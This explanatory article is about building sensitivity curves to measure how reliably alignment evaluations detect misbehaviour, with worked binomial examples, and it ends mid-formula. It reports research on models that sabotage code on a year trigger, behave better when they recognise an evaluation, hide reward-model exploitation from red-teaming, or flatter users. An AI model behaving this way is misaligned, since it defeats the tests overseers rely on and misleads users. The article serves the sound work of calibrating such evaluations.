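# Sensitivity curves and detection thresholds for AI alignment evaluations

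## What is a sensitivity curve, and why would an AI evaluation need one?

An alignment evaluation tests how an AI model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users, tells them what they want to hear, or helps with requests it ought to refuse. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. In most alignment evaluations of language models, researchers write prompts or scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, then collect its responses. A judge, which may be a person but is often another language model, labels each response as showing the behaviour or not. The pass rate is the share of responses that the judge does not flag, and a developer who publishes only one number from the evaluation usually publishes this rate.

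A sensitivity curve shows how well an evaluation detects a misbehaviour as the misbehaviour becomes more frequent. To make one, researchers put a known misbehaviour into several copies of a model, weakly in some and strongly in others. They run the evaluation on every copy and plot how often it reports the misbehaviour against how often the copy actually shows it. The plot runs from faint misbehaviour on the left to blatant on the right, so a reader can see roughly where the evaluation starts to work. Engineers, chemists and psychologists have drawn such plots for decades, but the idea is new enough in AI evaluation that its vocabulary has not settled.

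### Testing the test

When a developer evaluates a new model for deception and finds none, either the model does not deceive, or it does and the evaluation missed it. The result is the same in both cases.

The second possibility is plausible. *When can we trust model evaluations?*, a 2023 forum post, says that in most evaluations at the time, researchers simply ran the model on a dataset without any special training beforehand. The results depend on the assumption that the model does not game the evaluation. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, collects cases where that assumption or a related one looks doubtful. Igor Ivanov found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, mentioned being in an evaluation in over 80% of transcripts while showing almost no misalignment, and that misbehaviour reappeared once he removed this awareness. Hubinger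 and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. An evaluation whose prompts never mention 2024 would miss this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters prefer responses that agree with them even when the responses are wrong, so an evaluation of flattery that relies on such raters is biased in favour of the flattery it is supposed to detect.

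Researchers test an evaluation by running it on a model they know misbehaves, because they made it do so, and checking whether the evaluation detects the misbehaviour. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists breed for study, and its misbehaviour is called an induced behaviour.

The share of bad behaviour an evaluation misses also matters because researchers use evaluation scores to decide whether a remedy works. In 2026 Anthropic used AI agents as automated researchers to look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One of its measures was the fraction of the gap between the baseline's benchmark score and a perfect score that a method closed. If a benchmark misses a constant share of bad responses and raises no false flags, this fraction is still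 correct, because the same factor shrinks the gap before and after training. But if the new training makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to spot, the fraction overstates the improvement. Anthropic also tested its best method with Petri, a behavioural audit that runs over many turns of conversation, and the method stayed safer there. That is a sensible cross-check, though the audit must also miss some misbehaviour.

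### The proposal

*Calibrating alignment evals* argues that a pass rate doesn't show the smallest misalignment an evaluation could detect. Its proposed remedy builds on mutation testing, a technique for checking software tests. A programmer makes small deliberate faults in a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and reruns the test suite on each faulty version. The suite has caught the fault if any test fails, but if every test still passes, there may be a gap in what the suite checks. The share of faults caught, which programmers call the mutation score, measures the quality of the tests, not the program.

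The author had some reason to look to software, having used symbolic execution (an analysis that follows a program's possible paths without running it on particular inputs) and related methods to examine solutions to HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. Bugs appeared in 38.5% of the model-written solutions that passed every test, and in 17.4% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. These self-published figures are about code, and they are the author's only measurements in the post, but they illustrate how much a widely used test suite can miss.

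For alignment, the counterpart of a faulty program is a model that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples) to be sycophantic, to misbehave on a trigger, to seek power in subtle ways or to comply selectively. The counterpart of the mutation score is the fraction of these models that the evaluation catches. Unlike a changed operator in a program, sycophancy comes in degrees. A model may flatter one user in fifty or every second one. If researchers test an evaluation only on models that flatter every second user, it may catch all of them and still be useless for detecting models that flatter one in fifty. The fraction caught therefore depends as much on the choice of faults as on the evaluation.

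The post suggests varying the intensity of each type of misalignment, for example from a 5% to a 50% sycophancy rate, and plotting the probability of detection as a sensitivity curve. The area under the curve is the evaluation's "discriminative power" for that type of misbehaviour. The x-intercept, where the curve meets the horizontal axis, is the "detection threshold", the least misalignment that the evaluation can detect.

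The post proposes this in two sentences and reports no such experiment. Neither definition works as written. The curve of an evaluation that sometimes raises false alarms never touches the horizontal axis, and the area changes with the range of intensities the researcher chooses. The author concedes that fine-tuning many variants of a frontier model is expensive, and doubts whether calibration can be trusted when the test subject can model the testing process.

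### What a 97% pass rate leaves open

*Calibrating alignment evals* is motivated by the claim that a 97% pass rate means something very different when the evaluation's sensitivity is 60% than when it is 99%. The post does not include the short calculation that shows this.

Let x be the share of the model's responses that really show the behaviour. Let s be the judge hit rate, the chance that the judge flags a response that shows it, and f the judge false positive rate, the chance that the judge flags a response that does not. The share of responses that the judge flags is then, on average,

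q = s·x + f·(1 − x),

and solving for x gives

x = (q − f) / (s − f).

A pass rate of 97% means q = 3%. If the judge never flags a harmless response, then f = 0 and x = q / s. The true rate of misbehaviour is then 0.03 / 0.60, or 5%, if the judge's hit rate is 60%, and 0.03 / 0.99, or about 3%, if it is 99%. The table also includes judges that flag some harmless responses.

| Judge false positive rate f | True rate x if s = 60% | True rate x if s = 99% |
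|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |

One response in twenty against one in thirty-three is a real difference, though "very different" overstates it. The claim is stronger for behaviours that judges mostly miss. With a hit rate of 10% and no false flags, a 97% pass rate would mean that the model misbehaves in 30% of its responses. The table's last row matters as much as its first, because a judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses will produce a 97% pass rate for a model that does nothing wrong.

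### Per response and per model

All of this treats sensitivity as a property of the judge, who looks at one response at a time. But the post defines sensitivity as the fraction of planted faults that the evaluation catches, where each fault is a whole model. These two quantities can differ widely.

The judge with the 60% hit rate and no false positives has a 3% chance of flagging any given response from a model that misbehaves in 5% of its responses. If the evaluation collects 100 responses and reports the behaviour after a single flag, it catches this model with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. With the same judge and model but only ten responses, the probability falls to 26%. Even a flawless judge does not guarantee a sensitive evaluation, because it would find nothing wrong with the models that sabotage code only in 2024 if all the prompts came from 2023.

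The claim about 60% and 99% is much stronger on the per-model reading, although the 97% figure is then irrelevant and only the verdict counts. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some misbehaviour, and an evaluation that never raises a false alarm finds nothing. If the evaluation catches 60% of models with the behaviour, Bayes' rule puts the remaining chance at (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%. If it catches 99%, the remaining chance is about 0.25%.

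It is safer to say "judge hit rate" (s) for single responses and "detection probability" for whole models, because "sensitivity" is easily used for both.

### The parts of the curve

The horizontal axis of a sensitivity curve shows the intensity x, the rate at which the model actually exhibits the behaviour. Researchers have to measure x separately from the evaluation under test. If they took x from the evaluation's own output, they would be comparing the evaluation with itself, and any misbehaviour it failed to detect would be missing from both axes.

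The vertical axis shows D(x), the probability that the whole evaluation reports the behaviour in a model of intensity x. One run on one model yields only a yes or a no, so the probability is defined over repeated runs, with fresh responses from the same model and with other models of the same intensity. D(x) also depends on a rule for when the evaluation counts as reporting the behaviour. A pass rate of 97% becomes a yes or a no only once someone sets a cut-off, such as three flagged responses in a hundred, and a different cut-off gives a different curve. *Calibrating alignment evals* contains no such rule, so anyone who carries out its proposal must supply one.

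The height of the curve at zero, D(0), is the false alarm rate, written α, which is the chance that the evaluation reports the behaviour in a model that lacks it. The range in the post's example starts at 5%, so it leaves this point out. The omission matters because an evaluation that reports sycophancy in every model would detect it every time from 5% to 50%, and only a test on a model without sycophancy would reveal the fault.

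A typical curve starts at height α on the left, ideally a few per cent or less, and climbs as the misbehaviour grows more frequent. The cut-off largely determines how it climbs. If a single flagged response is enough and the judge makes no false flags, the curve rises steeply from the start and then flattens. If several flags are needed, it stays low for a while before rising, in the shape of a stretched S. Towards the right, the curve levels off near 1 if the evaluation reliably catches blatant misbehaviour, and lower if some model organisms go undetected however badly they misbehave, for instance because the prompts never contain their trigger. An evaluation with no power has a flat line at height α, since it raises the alarm equally often for models that misbehave and models that don't.

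### Older relatives

Inspectors of metal parts plot the probability of finding a crack against its size, and they commonly quote the size that an inspection finds with 90% probability, at 95% confidence. Chemists state a procedure's limit of detection, which is the lowest concentration of a substance that the procedure can reliably distinguish from a blank sample containing none. Perception researchers plot a psychometric function, which relates the strength of a light or sound to the proportion of trials on which an observer detects it.

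Perception researchers have already made some of the mistakes that AI evaluators could make. According to the National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*, Gustav Fechner developed the classical methods in 1860 to find a sharp threshold below which a stimulus has no effect. The idea of a sharp threshold dominated until the 1950s, when extensive experiments produced evidence against it. Researchers now set the threshold by convention, as the stimulus strength at which an observer reaches a stated level of performance, such as 75% correct. The classical methods also mixed up how well people perceive with how readily they say yes, which researchers fixed by also counting the yeses on trials with no stimulus. An evaluation with a generous cut-off is like an observer who says yes to everything, and α is used to detect this problem.

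Test samples are easier to prepare precisely in the older fields than in AI evaluation. An inspector can cut a notch of known length into a test piece, and a chemist can dilute a solution to a known strength. Researchers can add more bad examples to a model's training data, but they can't set the model to be sycophantic in exactly 5% of its responses. They have to measure it after training to find out how much it changed.

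## How can the intensity of an induced behaviour be varied and measured?

*Calibrating alignment evals* proposes moving a model's sycophancy rate from 5% to 50% but doesn't explain how. A researcher can switch to a different model or change the prompt, the training data, or the model's weights and internal activations. The dose is the setting the researcher chooses, and for most methods the researcher can learn what intensity x it produces only by measuring it.

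### Ways to set a dose

The most exact method changes no model at all. Researchers take one model that misbehaves most of the time and one clean model, and a small program sends each request to one of them at random. If the misbehaving model shows the behaviour in a share b of its responses and the clean one in a share c, then sending a fraction p of requests to the misbehaving model gives

x = p·b + (1 − p)·c.

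With b = 80% and c = 1%, a target of 5% needs p = 0.04 / 0.79, or about 5.1%. Researchers can set p as finely as they like, and they need only one misbehaving model. If the evaluation's prompts don't depend on earlier answers, researchers can collect both models' responses once and mix the saved responses to produce each intensity.

The drawback is that the bad responses are all as bad as the misbehaving model makes them, and the rest show none of the misbehaviour. A model that has become slightly sycophantic in training may instead give many mildly flattering answers. In a long conversation, the program also has to pick one model and keep using it, or the character of the replies changes from turn to turn. An evaluation that inspects activations has no single model to inspect.

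Using a system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, takes even less effort. A researcher can tell the model to go along with the user's mistakes and make the wording milder or stronger, but this gives only a few rough levels of intensity. Telling the model to flatter one user in twenty is unlikely to produce flattery in 5% of conversations, because the model sees one conversation at a time and can't keep count. Putting the instruction into 5% of conversations works better, though this is the mixing method with one model in both roles. The instruction may also clash with the evaluation's own system prompt, and a judge who reads the whole transcript will see it.

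Researchers can also fine-tune a series of models on datasets with different shares of bad examples, as a team at OpenAI has done. Each point on the horizontal axis then requires at least one training run. Researchers can set the share exactly, but its effect is hard to predict. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small open models on 1,000 examples that encouraged researchers to share and keep their data. The models became careless with the private data of app users. Mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples reduced the original examples to as little as a fifth of the data, but the carelessness stayed high and did not fall steadily. Adding good examples about privacy did remove it. This is an unusual case because the original examples were harmless in their own context, but it shows that the content of the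 good examples can matter more than their share.

One training run can yield many doses if researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. They multiply the finished update Δ by a number α before adding it to the original weights θ₀:

θ(α) = θ₀ + α·Δ.

*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) applies this formula at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without retraining, but it does so to limit regressions from training and does not plant any misbehaviour. *LARA* (2026) tests a related kind of adapter and finds that changing a similar coefficient moves perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) steadily from the original model's value to the trained model's. It does not claim that intermediate settings produce a separately useful behaviour.

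Halving an adapter's strength does not necessarily halve how often the model misbehaves. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) blends the weights of two driving-scenario generators, one realistic and one adversarial, and argues that the blended model can earn more reward than the average of the two original models' rewards. This nonlinear effect is useful for generating driving scenarios, but it makes α a poor guide to x.

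Steering needs no training. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers average the difference between the activations for text that shows a behaviour and text that doesn't. They then add a multiple of this average, called the steering vector, to the model's activations as it runs. They can set the multiple, or coefficient, to any value and change it with no extra work.

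However, the same coefficient has different effects in different models. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy vector for each of four open models from 100 pairs of answers and tried ten coefficients from −6 to 30. Mistral 7B broke down at 6 and Llama 3.1 8B at 20, while the Qwen and Phi models still gave usable answers at 28. At 6, the highest usable coefficient for Llama, the vector did not significantly increase sycophancy on factual questions.

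The available range may also exclude the intensities a researcher needs. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), steering changed a Gemma model's sycophancy rate almost linearly, but only between 63% and 82%, so this method can't produce a model with a 5% rate. On Llama, one vector taken from a different type of sycophancy changed the rate by only 11 percentage points, and a linear fit explained about half of the variation.

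Researchers can instead keep the misbehaviour strong and narrow the condition that triggers it. If a model sabotages code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, and 5% of coding prompts do so, it sabotages 5% of its coding tasks. A rarer condition gives a lower rate but usually requires a new training run. The rate also depends on the prompts as much as on the model, so a curve made this way mostly shows how often the evaluation's prompts contain the trigger.

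### From dose to measured rate

Identical training can affect different models very differently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned eight open models on the same thirteen datasets with the same settings and scored the change in each from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The researchers suspect that their adapters left much of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged.

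So researchers have to measure x on every finished model, and they need large samples to do it. For a true rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 100 responses, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000. These margins assume independent responses, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so using many prompts is better than repeating a few.

The prompts and judge used to measure x also have to differ from those of the evaluation under test. Suppose the evaluation's judge catches half of all sycophantic responses and produces no false positives, and researchers also use it to measure x. They would then record a model that is sycophantic in 10% of its responses as 5% sycophantic. If the evaluation detects this model, the curve will show a detection at 5% when the true rate is 10%. The judge's misses shift the whole curve to the left and make the evaluation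 look twice as sensitive as it is.

Prompts can mislead in the same way, because a rate depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48. Researchers who report x therefore need to say which requests they measured it on. Requests that users would actually send are the natural choice, if a sample is available.

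A separate judge can also give a wrong rate. In the agent tests of *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), where one of the misbehaviours was murder, an earlier judge based on GPT-4.1 flagged about twice as many murders as it should have. The excess also varied between training conditions. Researchers can correct for constant judge errors with x = (q − f) / (s − f), but errors that change with the dose distort the horizontal axis. It is safer to have people label a sample of responses at every dose and to estimate s and f separately for each.

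Measurements can depend heavily on the judge, and also on the day of the test. In Sharma and colleagues' steering experiment, the three judges differed by up to 45 points where the results were least certain. *Shared SFT Lessons* reports a gap of 0.083 between two models that shrank to 0.002 once the researchers measured both together. They now prefer to run such comparisons in a single session, and otherwise retest the unmodified model with each batch to check whether the measurements have drifted.

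### The zero-dose control

The left end of the curve, D(0), is measured on a model without the behaviour. A zero-dose control is a better choice than the unmodified original because fine-tuning and steering change more than the intended behaviour. Answers may become clumsier or stop making sense, and an evaluation that reacts to this will seem to have detected the misbehaviour. The control goes through the same procedure minus the behaviour, so that it shares as many of these side effects as possible.

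For fine-tuning, the usual control is a model trained on the same prompts with good answers. Domingues and colleagues trained controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and these models showed almost no misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and trained controls on good advice in the same fields. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the controls did so at most 0.42% of the time.

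The match was imperfect, though, because the harmful versions gave incoherent answers 4% to 18% of the time, compared with 1% to 7.5% for the twins. An evaluation that detects only incoherence could therefore still tell the two groups apart, and a badly damaged model organism may be easy to catch just because it is incoherent.

The proper control for steering is a random vector of the same length, added with the same coefficient. Setting the coefficient to zero restores the original model, so it doesn't control for side effects, which grow with the coefficient. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares its sycophancy vectors with ten random ones. It also chooses each coefficient on one half of the questions and tests mostly on the other, because choosing it on the test questions would inflate the result.

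Vetter and colleagues also steered single features, which are directions that a separate tool extracted from the activations. On three of the models, fifty randomly chosen features produced average misalignment rates of 0.2% or less at their best coherent settings, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen by their meaning. Sharma and colleagues did not run a random-vector control. They concede that where their vector reduced sycophancy, it may have done so partly by making the models more disagreeable in general.

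The same idea applies to the other methods. In a mixture, a harmlessly fine-tuned model replaces the misbehaving one and receives the same share of requests. A system prompt gets an innocuous instruction of similar length, and a model with a trigger learns a harmless reaction to it.

### The persona-subspace experiment

Nadaf's experiment varies the dose in fine steps, includes a control at every dose and uses a judge tested beforehand. Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without fine-tuning it. The model wrote neutral responses to questions about medicine, finance, sports and code, then read each response twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as carefully cautious. The response was identical in both readings, so the difference in activations mainly reflected the prompt's description of the writer.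 The directions of this difference overlapped strongly across the four subjects, and Nadaf calls the space they span a persona subspace.

Nadaf then added the leading direction to the activations at three middle layers while the model answered new questions. A dose of 0.30 means that the added vector was 30% of the typical size of the activations. Nadaf tested ten doses from 0.10 to 1.50, with 700 responses at each, and ran a second series with a random vector of the same size. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

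| Dose | Misaligned | Coherent | Mean alignment score | Misaligned with random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.0 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 90.9 | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 79.9 | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 61.5 | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 38.8 | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 7.0 | 1.6% |

Before the run, Nadaf limited the main analysis to doses up to 0.30 and chose the slope of a straight line as its test statistic. The slope is 2.21, or about 22 percentage points of misalignment per 0.1 of dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 3.98. The interval excludes zero, so the direction induces misalignment, but it is too wide to predict the rate at a given dose. A straight line also fits the data badly, since the line fitted to these five points gives a misalignment rate of about −8% at a dose of 0.10. Evaluators would most like to have several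 models with rates between 1% and 5%, but nearly all of that range lies between doses of 0.15 and 0.20.

At 0.50 the measured rate drops to 5.4% because only 4.7% of the responses were still coherent. Of those, 87% were misaligned, so the drop is not a recovery. (The rate is slightly higher than the coherent share, presumably because Nadaf averaged it over prompts and left out answers close to the subjects of the fine-tuned models used for comparison.) Plotting detection against this rate would put a mostly incoherent model next to the mildly misaligned one at 0.20. The random vector's line is flat only up to 0.30. At 0.50 the random vector also produced some misaligned answers, and from 0.75 on it left no coherent ones.

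Nadaf tested the judge in three ways before relying on it. First, it scored a reference answer known to be misaligned at 0 for alignment and 85 for coherence, and a known good one at 95 for alignment and 98 for coherence. Second, a published model organism had to reach at least 15% misalignment under this judge, and reached 24%. Third, the judge found no misaligned answers among 400 from the unmodified model. This last check supplies the zero point that the doses lack and puts the true rate below about 1%.

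These checks rule out gross errors, but the scores are coarse. In one set of 2,100 responses from a fine-tuned model, the judge used only ten different alignment scores, and more than four fifths of the responses scored either 20 or 30. With the cut-off at 30, the misalignment rate is roughly the share of responses that scored 20. The rate also depends on the counting rule. When Nadaf counted the same responses individually and included the previously excluded answers, the rate at the top dose rose from 45.4% to 58.3%.

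Nadaf also acknowledges a circularity, since the same judge had helped select the prompts. This matters less for the paper's main question, whether this direction causes misalignment, than it would for calibrating an evaluation. The experiment shows how intensity depends on dose, which gives the horizontal axis of a sensitivity curve. Drawing the curve would require running a separate evaluation on the steered models and recording how often it flagged them.

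### Models with the same rate

Even an exact x measures only how often the behaviour occurs. It leaves out how bad each instance is (severity), how many topics and kinds of misbehaviour are involved (breadth), and how well the model hides what it does (concealment).

Suppose two models are both sycophantic in 5% of their responses. One adds mild praise to one reply in twenty, on any subject, and admits it when asked. The other is sycophantic only on medical questions, which make up a twentieth of its requests. It always endorses the user's self-diagnosis on these questions and later denies having done so. An evaluation that has no medical prompts, or that relies on asking models about their habits, can detect only the first model, while one whose judge overlooks mild praise can detect only the second.

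Evaluations often reduce severity to a frequency by counting the runs that score at or above a cut-off. Anthropic does this for the benchmarks it made with Bloom, a tool that generates behavioural evaluations, by reporting the share of test runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. A model that scores 6 in every run gets 0%, while one that scores 10 in a tenth of its runs and 1 in the rest gets 10%.

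Steering changes both the frequency and the severity of a behaviour, as Nadaf's table shows, whereas mixing two models changes only the frequency. When the steering dose rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the mean alignment score fell from 94 to 80, while 5.6% of responses counted as misaligned. If those had all scored 0 and the rest had stayed at 94, the mean would still have been about 89. Most of the fall therefore came from responses that did not count as misaligned, many of which were presumably only somewhat worse than before. An evaluation might detect that general decline more or less easily than 5.6% of bad answers from a mixture, depending on its judge's criteria.

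Differences in breadth can be large. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), two fine-tuned models misbehaved at nearly the same rate on the subject of their training (51.6% and 51.7% of responses), but at different rates on general questions (4.0% and 19.8%). Bakman and colleagues tested models trained on texts about selecting farm animals by sex. These models gave misaligned answers to 29% to 51% of questions about gender equality among people, but to no more than 2% of the questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment.

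Domingues and colleagues compared their 104 fine-tuned models on eight separate behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, to measure how much models with the same overall rate can differ. Among 1,317 pairs with identical rates on the eight standard questions, the median pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where the two were furthest apart, on the same scale from no change to the worst possible result. Sampling noise alone would produce a difference of about 0.07. Deception was most often the behaviour that differed. Two model organisms with the same overall rate are therefore not necessarily interchangeable for testing a deception evaluation.

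Concealment can lower D(x) without changing x. Anthropic trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it does so. The model kept its objective hidden from automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that expose bad behaviour. A model that exploited reward models equally often but admitted it when asked would have the same x as Anthropic's but would need its own sensitivity curve. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on a collection of models that researchers trained in different ways to have hidden behaviours.

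## How is the curve computed and fitted?

Most evaluations of this kind produce a rate. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) calculates its rates from 100 test conversations for each model and behaviour. A rate is enough to rank models, but turning it into a detection probability requires deciding which rates count as a report.

### The decision rule

An evaluation needs two cut-offs to turn responses into a verdict. The first applies to each response's score, such as Bloom's 7 out of 10, and determines the judge's hit rate s and false positive rate f. A stricter score cut-off lowers both. The second applies to the whole evaluation. In the simplest version, the evaluation reports the behaviour if the judge flags at least k of the n responses.

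Domingues and colleagues call their score cut-offs design choices, and warn that a rate reported at a single setting mixes real differences between models with the effect of the setting. In their data, the ranking hardly changed when they tried other cut-offs (the mean rank correlation was 0.984). This suggests that the choice of cut-off has little effect on the ranking, but a verdict that depends on the number of flags can still flip if every model's count rises by two.

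An evaluator could instead use the average score, require a significant difference from a control model tested in the same session, or have a person read the transcripts and decide. Each rule has its own sensitivity curve. Whichever rule they choose, evaluators should fix it before seeing the results and apply it to every model, because no one can calculate the detection probability of a cut-off chosen afterwards.

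### From one response to the whole evaluation

With a count rule, the curve follows from the judge's error rates. The formula from the pass-rate calculation gives the chance that the judge flags any one response. Rearranged, it is

q(x) = f + (s − f)·x,

a straight line that starts at f for a model without the behaviour and reaches s for a model that shows it every time.

Now suppose that each of the n responses has this same chance q(x) of a flag, and that a flag on one response makes a flag on another neither more nor less likely. The number of flags then follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The detection probability is the chance of k flags or more:

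D(x) = P[Binomial(n, q(x)) ≥ k] = 1 − Σ C(n, i)·q(x)^i·(1 − q(x))^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n responses are flagged. The sum is the probability that too few responses are flagged to trigger a report.

The independence assumption is plausible if the evaluator draws each prompt separately from a large, varied pool and the judge sees one response at a time. It is less plausible for a suite that Bloom generates at a low diversity setting, where 50 conversations may be variants of ten scenarios. Flags then cluster by scenario, and the true curve is usually flatter than the one the formula gives.

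### A worked example

Suppose an evaluation of sycophancy collects n = 100 responses. Its judge flags 90% of sycophantic responses (s = 0.9) and 2% of the others (f = 0.02). If a fraction x of responses are sycophantic, the expected fraction flagged is q(x) = 0.02 + 0.88x. These numbers are invented, but this accuracy would not be unusual for a judge.

The evaluator first chooses the cut-off k, the number of flags at which the rule reports sycophancy. A model with no sycophancy still collects two flags on average, so a cut-off of three would raise a false alarm 32% of the time. The false alarm rate is 5.1% at k = 5, slightly above the 5% that many fields treat as the limit, and 1.5% at k = 6. Because flags come in whole numbers, no cut-off gives exactly 5%, and the evaluator has to accept a rate above or below it. The curve below uses k = 6.

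| Intensity x | Average number of flags | Detection probability D(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.9 | 6.9% |
| 2% | 3.8 | 17.5% |
| 3% | 4.6 | 32.0% |
| 4% | 5.5 | 47.7% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 62.3% |
| 7% | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| 10% | 10.8 | 96.5% |
| 15% | 15.2 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 19.6 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 46.0 | over 99.9% |

At an intensity of 5%, the average number of flags is above the cut-off, but the evaluation still misses the model 38% of the time because the count is often five or fewer by chance. The curve reaches 80% at an intensity a little below 7%.

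For this evaluation, nearly all the change in detection rate happens at sycophancy levels below 10%. *Calibrating alignment evals* suggests varying sycophancy from 5% to 50%, but ten evenly spaced levels over that range would give one point with a detection rate of 62% and nine between 96% and 100%. The plot would show that the evaluation is good at finding blatant flattery, but almost nothing about where it stops working.

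### What moves the curve

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time. Where n or f changes, k also changes to keep the false alarm rate at 2% or below.

| Evaluation | Cut-off k | D(0) | D(2%) | D(5%) | D(10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 1.5% | 17.5% | 62.3% | 96.5% |
| Lower cut-off | 5 | 5.1% | 32.3% | 77.4% | 98.7% |
| Higher cut-off | 8 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 31.0% | 85.8% |
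| 50 responses | 4 | 1.8% | 11.8% | 39.9% | 80.3% |
| 200 responses | 9 | 2.0% | 33.9% | 89.8% | over 99.9% |
| Judge with f = 0 | 1 | 0% | 83.7% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| Judge with f = 5% | 11 | 1.1% | 7.2% | 31.9% | 80.8% |

Changing k trades misses against false alarms. Lowering it by one flag raises detection at 5% by 15 percentage points and more than triples the false alarm rate, but doesn't make the evaluation any better at telling the models apart. Comparing two evaluations at different false alarm rates therefore mostly compares their cut-offs.

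More responses improve the evaluation because the number of flags varies less relative to its average. But the evaluator has to raise the cut-off, k, along with the number of responses, n. If k stays at 6 while n doubles, a clean model gets four flags on average and the false alarm rate rises to 21%.

The judge's false positive rate has the largest effect in the table. With no false positives, a single flag proves that the model is sometimes sycophantic, and the evaluation has an 84% chance of catching a model that is sycophantic in 2% of its responses. At f = 5%, a clean model produces about five flags, so the cut-off has to rise to 11, and the chance of catching the sycophantic model drops to 7%. For rare misbehaviour, an evaluator may gain more by removing the judge's last few false positives than by doubling the number of responses.

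The hit rate s enters the formula only through the product (s − f)·x, so lowering s stretches the curve to the right without changing its shape. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.6 stretches the curve by a factor of 0.88 / 0.58, or about 1.5, so the evaluation reaches its 62% detection probability at an intensity of 7.6% instead of 5%.

### Estimating the curve from real runs

The formula assumes that the model misbehaves on the evaluation's prompts as often as it does elsewhere and that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. To find out whether the real evaluation performs as well as the formula predicts, researchers have to run it on model organisms and count the reports. With a limited number of runs, the points scatter, so researchers fit a smooth curve through them.

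Perception researchers have a standard curve for this, the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give it in a general form with four parameters. In the notation used here it is

D(x) = α + (1 − α − λ)·F(x).

F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The false alarm rate α sets the floor of the curve, and the miss rate λ sets its ceiling at 1 − λ. Psychologists call these the guess rate and the lapse rate. The other two parameters sit inside F. One convenient choice is

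F(x) = x^b / (x^b + m^b),

where m is the location, the intensity at which the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling, and b is the slope, which controls how abruptly it rises. This F is exactly 0 at x = 0, so D(0) = α as it should. A plain logistic curve in x would already be above its floor at zero.

The location m indicates roughly how much misbehaviour there must be before the evaluation starts to detect it. When b is high, the evaluation goes from detecting almost nothing to being nearly reliable within a narrow range of misbehaviour. A low b widens that range, and a negative result within it is only weak evidence that the model behaves well. The miss rate λ is the share of strongly misbehaving models that the evaluation fails to detect.

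Suppose researchers build 40 separate model organisms at each of five intensities of sycophancy, plus 40 zero-dose controls that show none, and run the sycophancy evaluation once on each model.

| Intensity x | Reports in 40 runs | Observed share | Fitted curve | Binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 6 | 15.0% | 14.7% | 17.5% |
| 4% | 17 | 42.5% | 43.0% | 47.7% |
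| 8% | 30 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 89.8% |
| 16% | 35 | 87.5% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| 32% | 36 | 90.0% | 90.2% | over 99.9% |

The usual method of fitting is maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. If the evaluation reported R of the N models at a given level, that level contributes

R·log D(x) + (N − R)·log(1 − D(x)),

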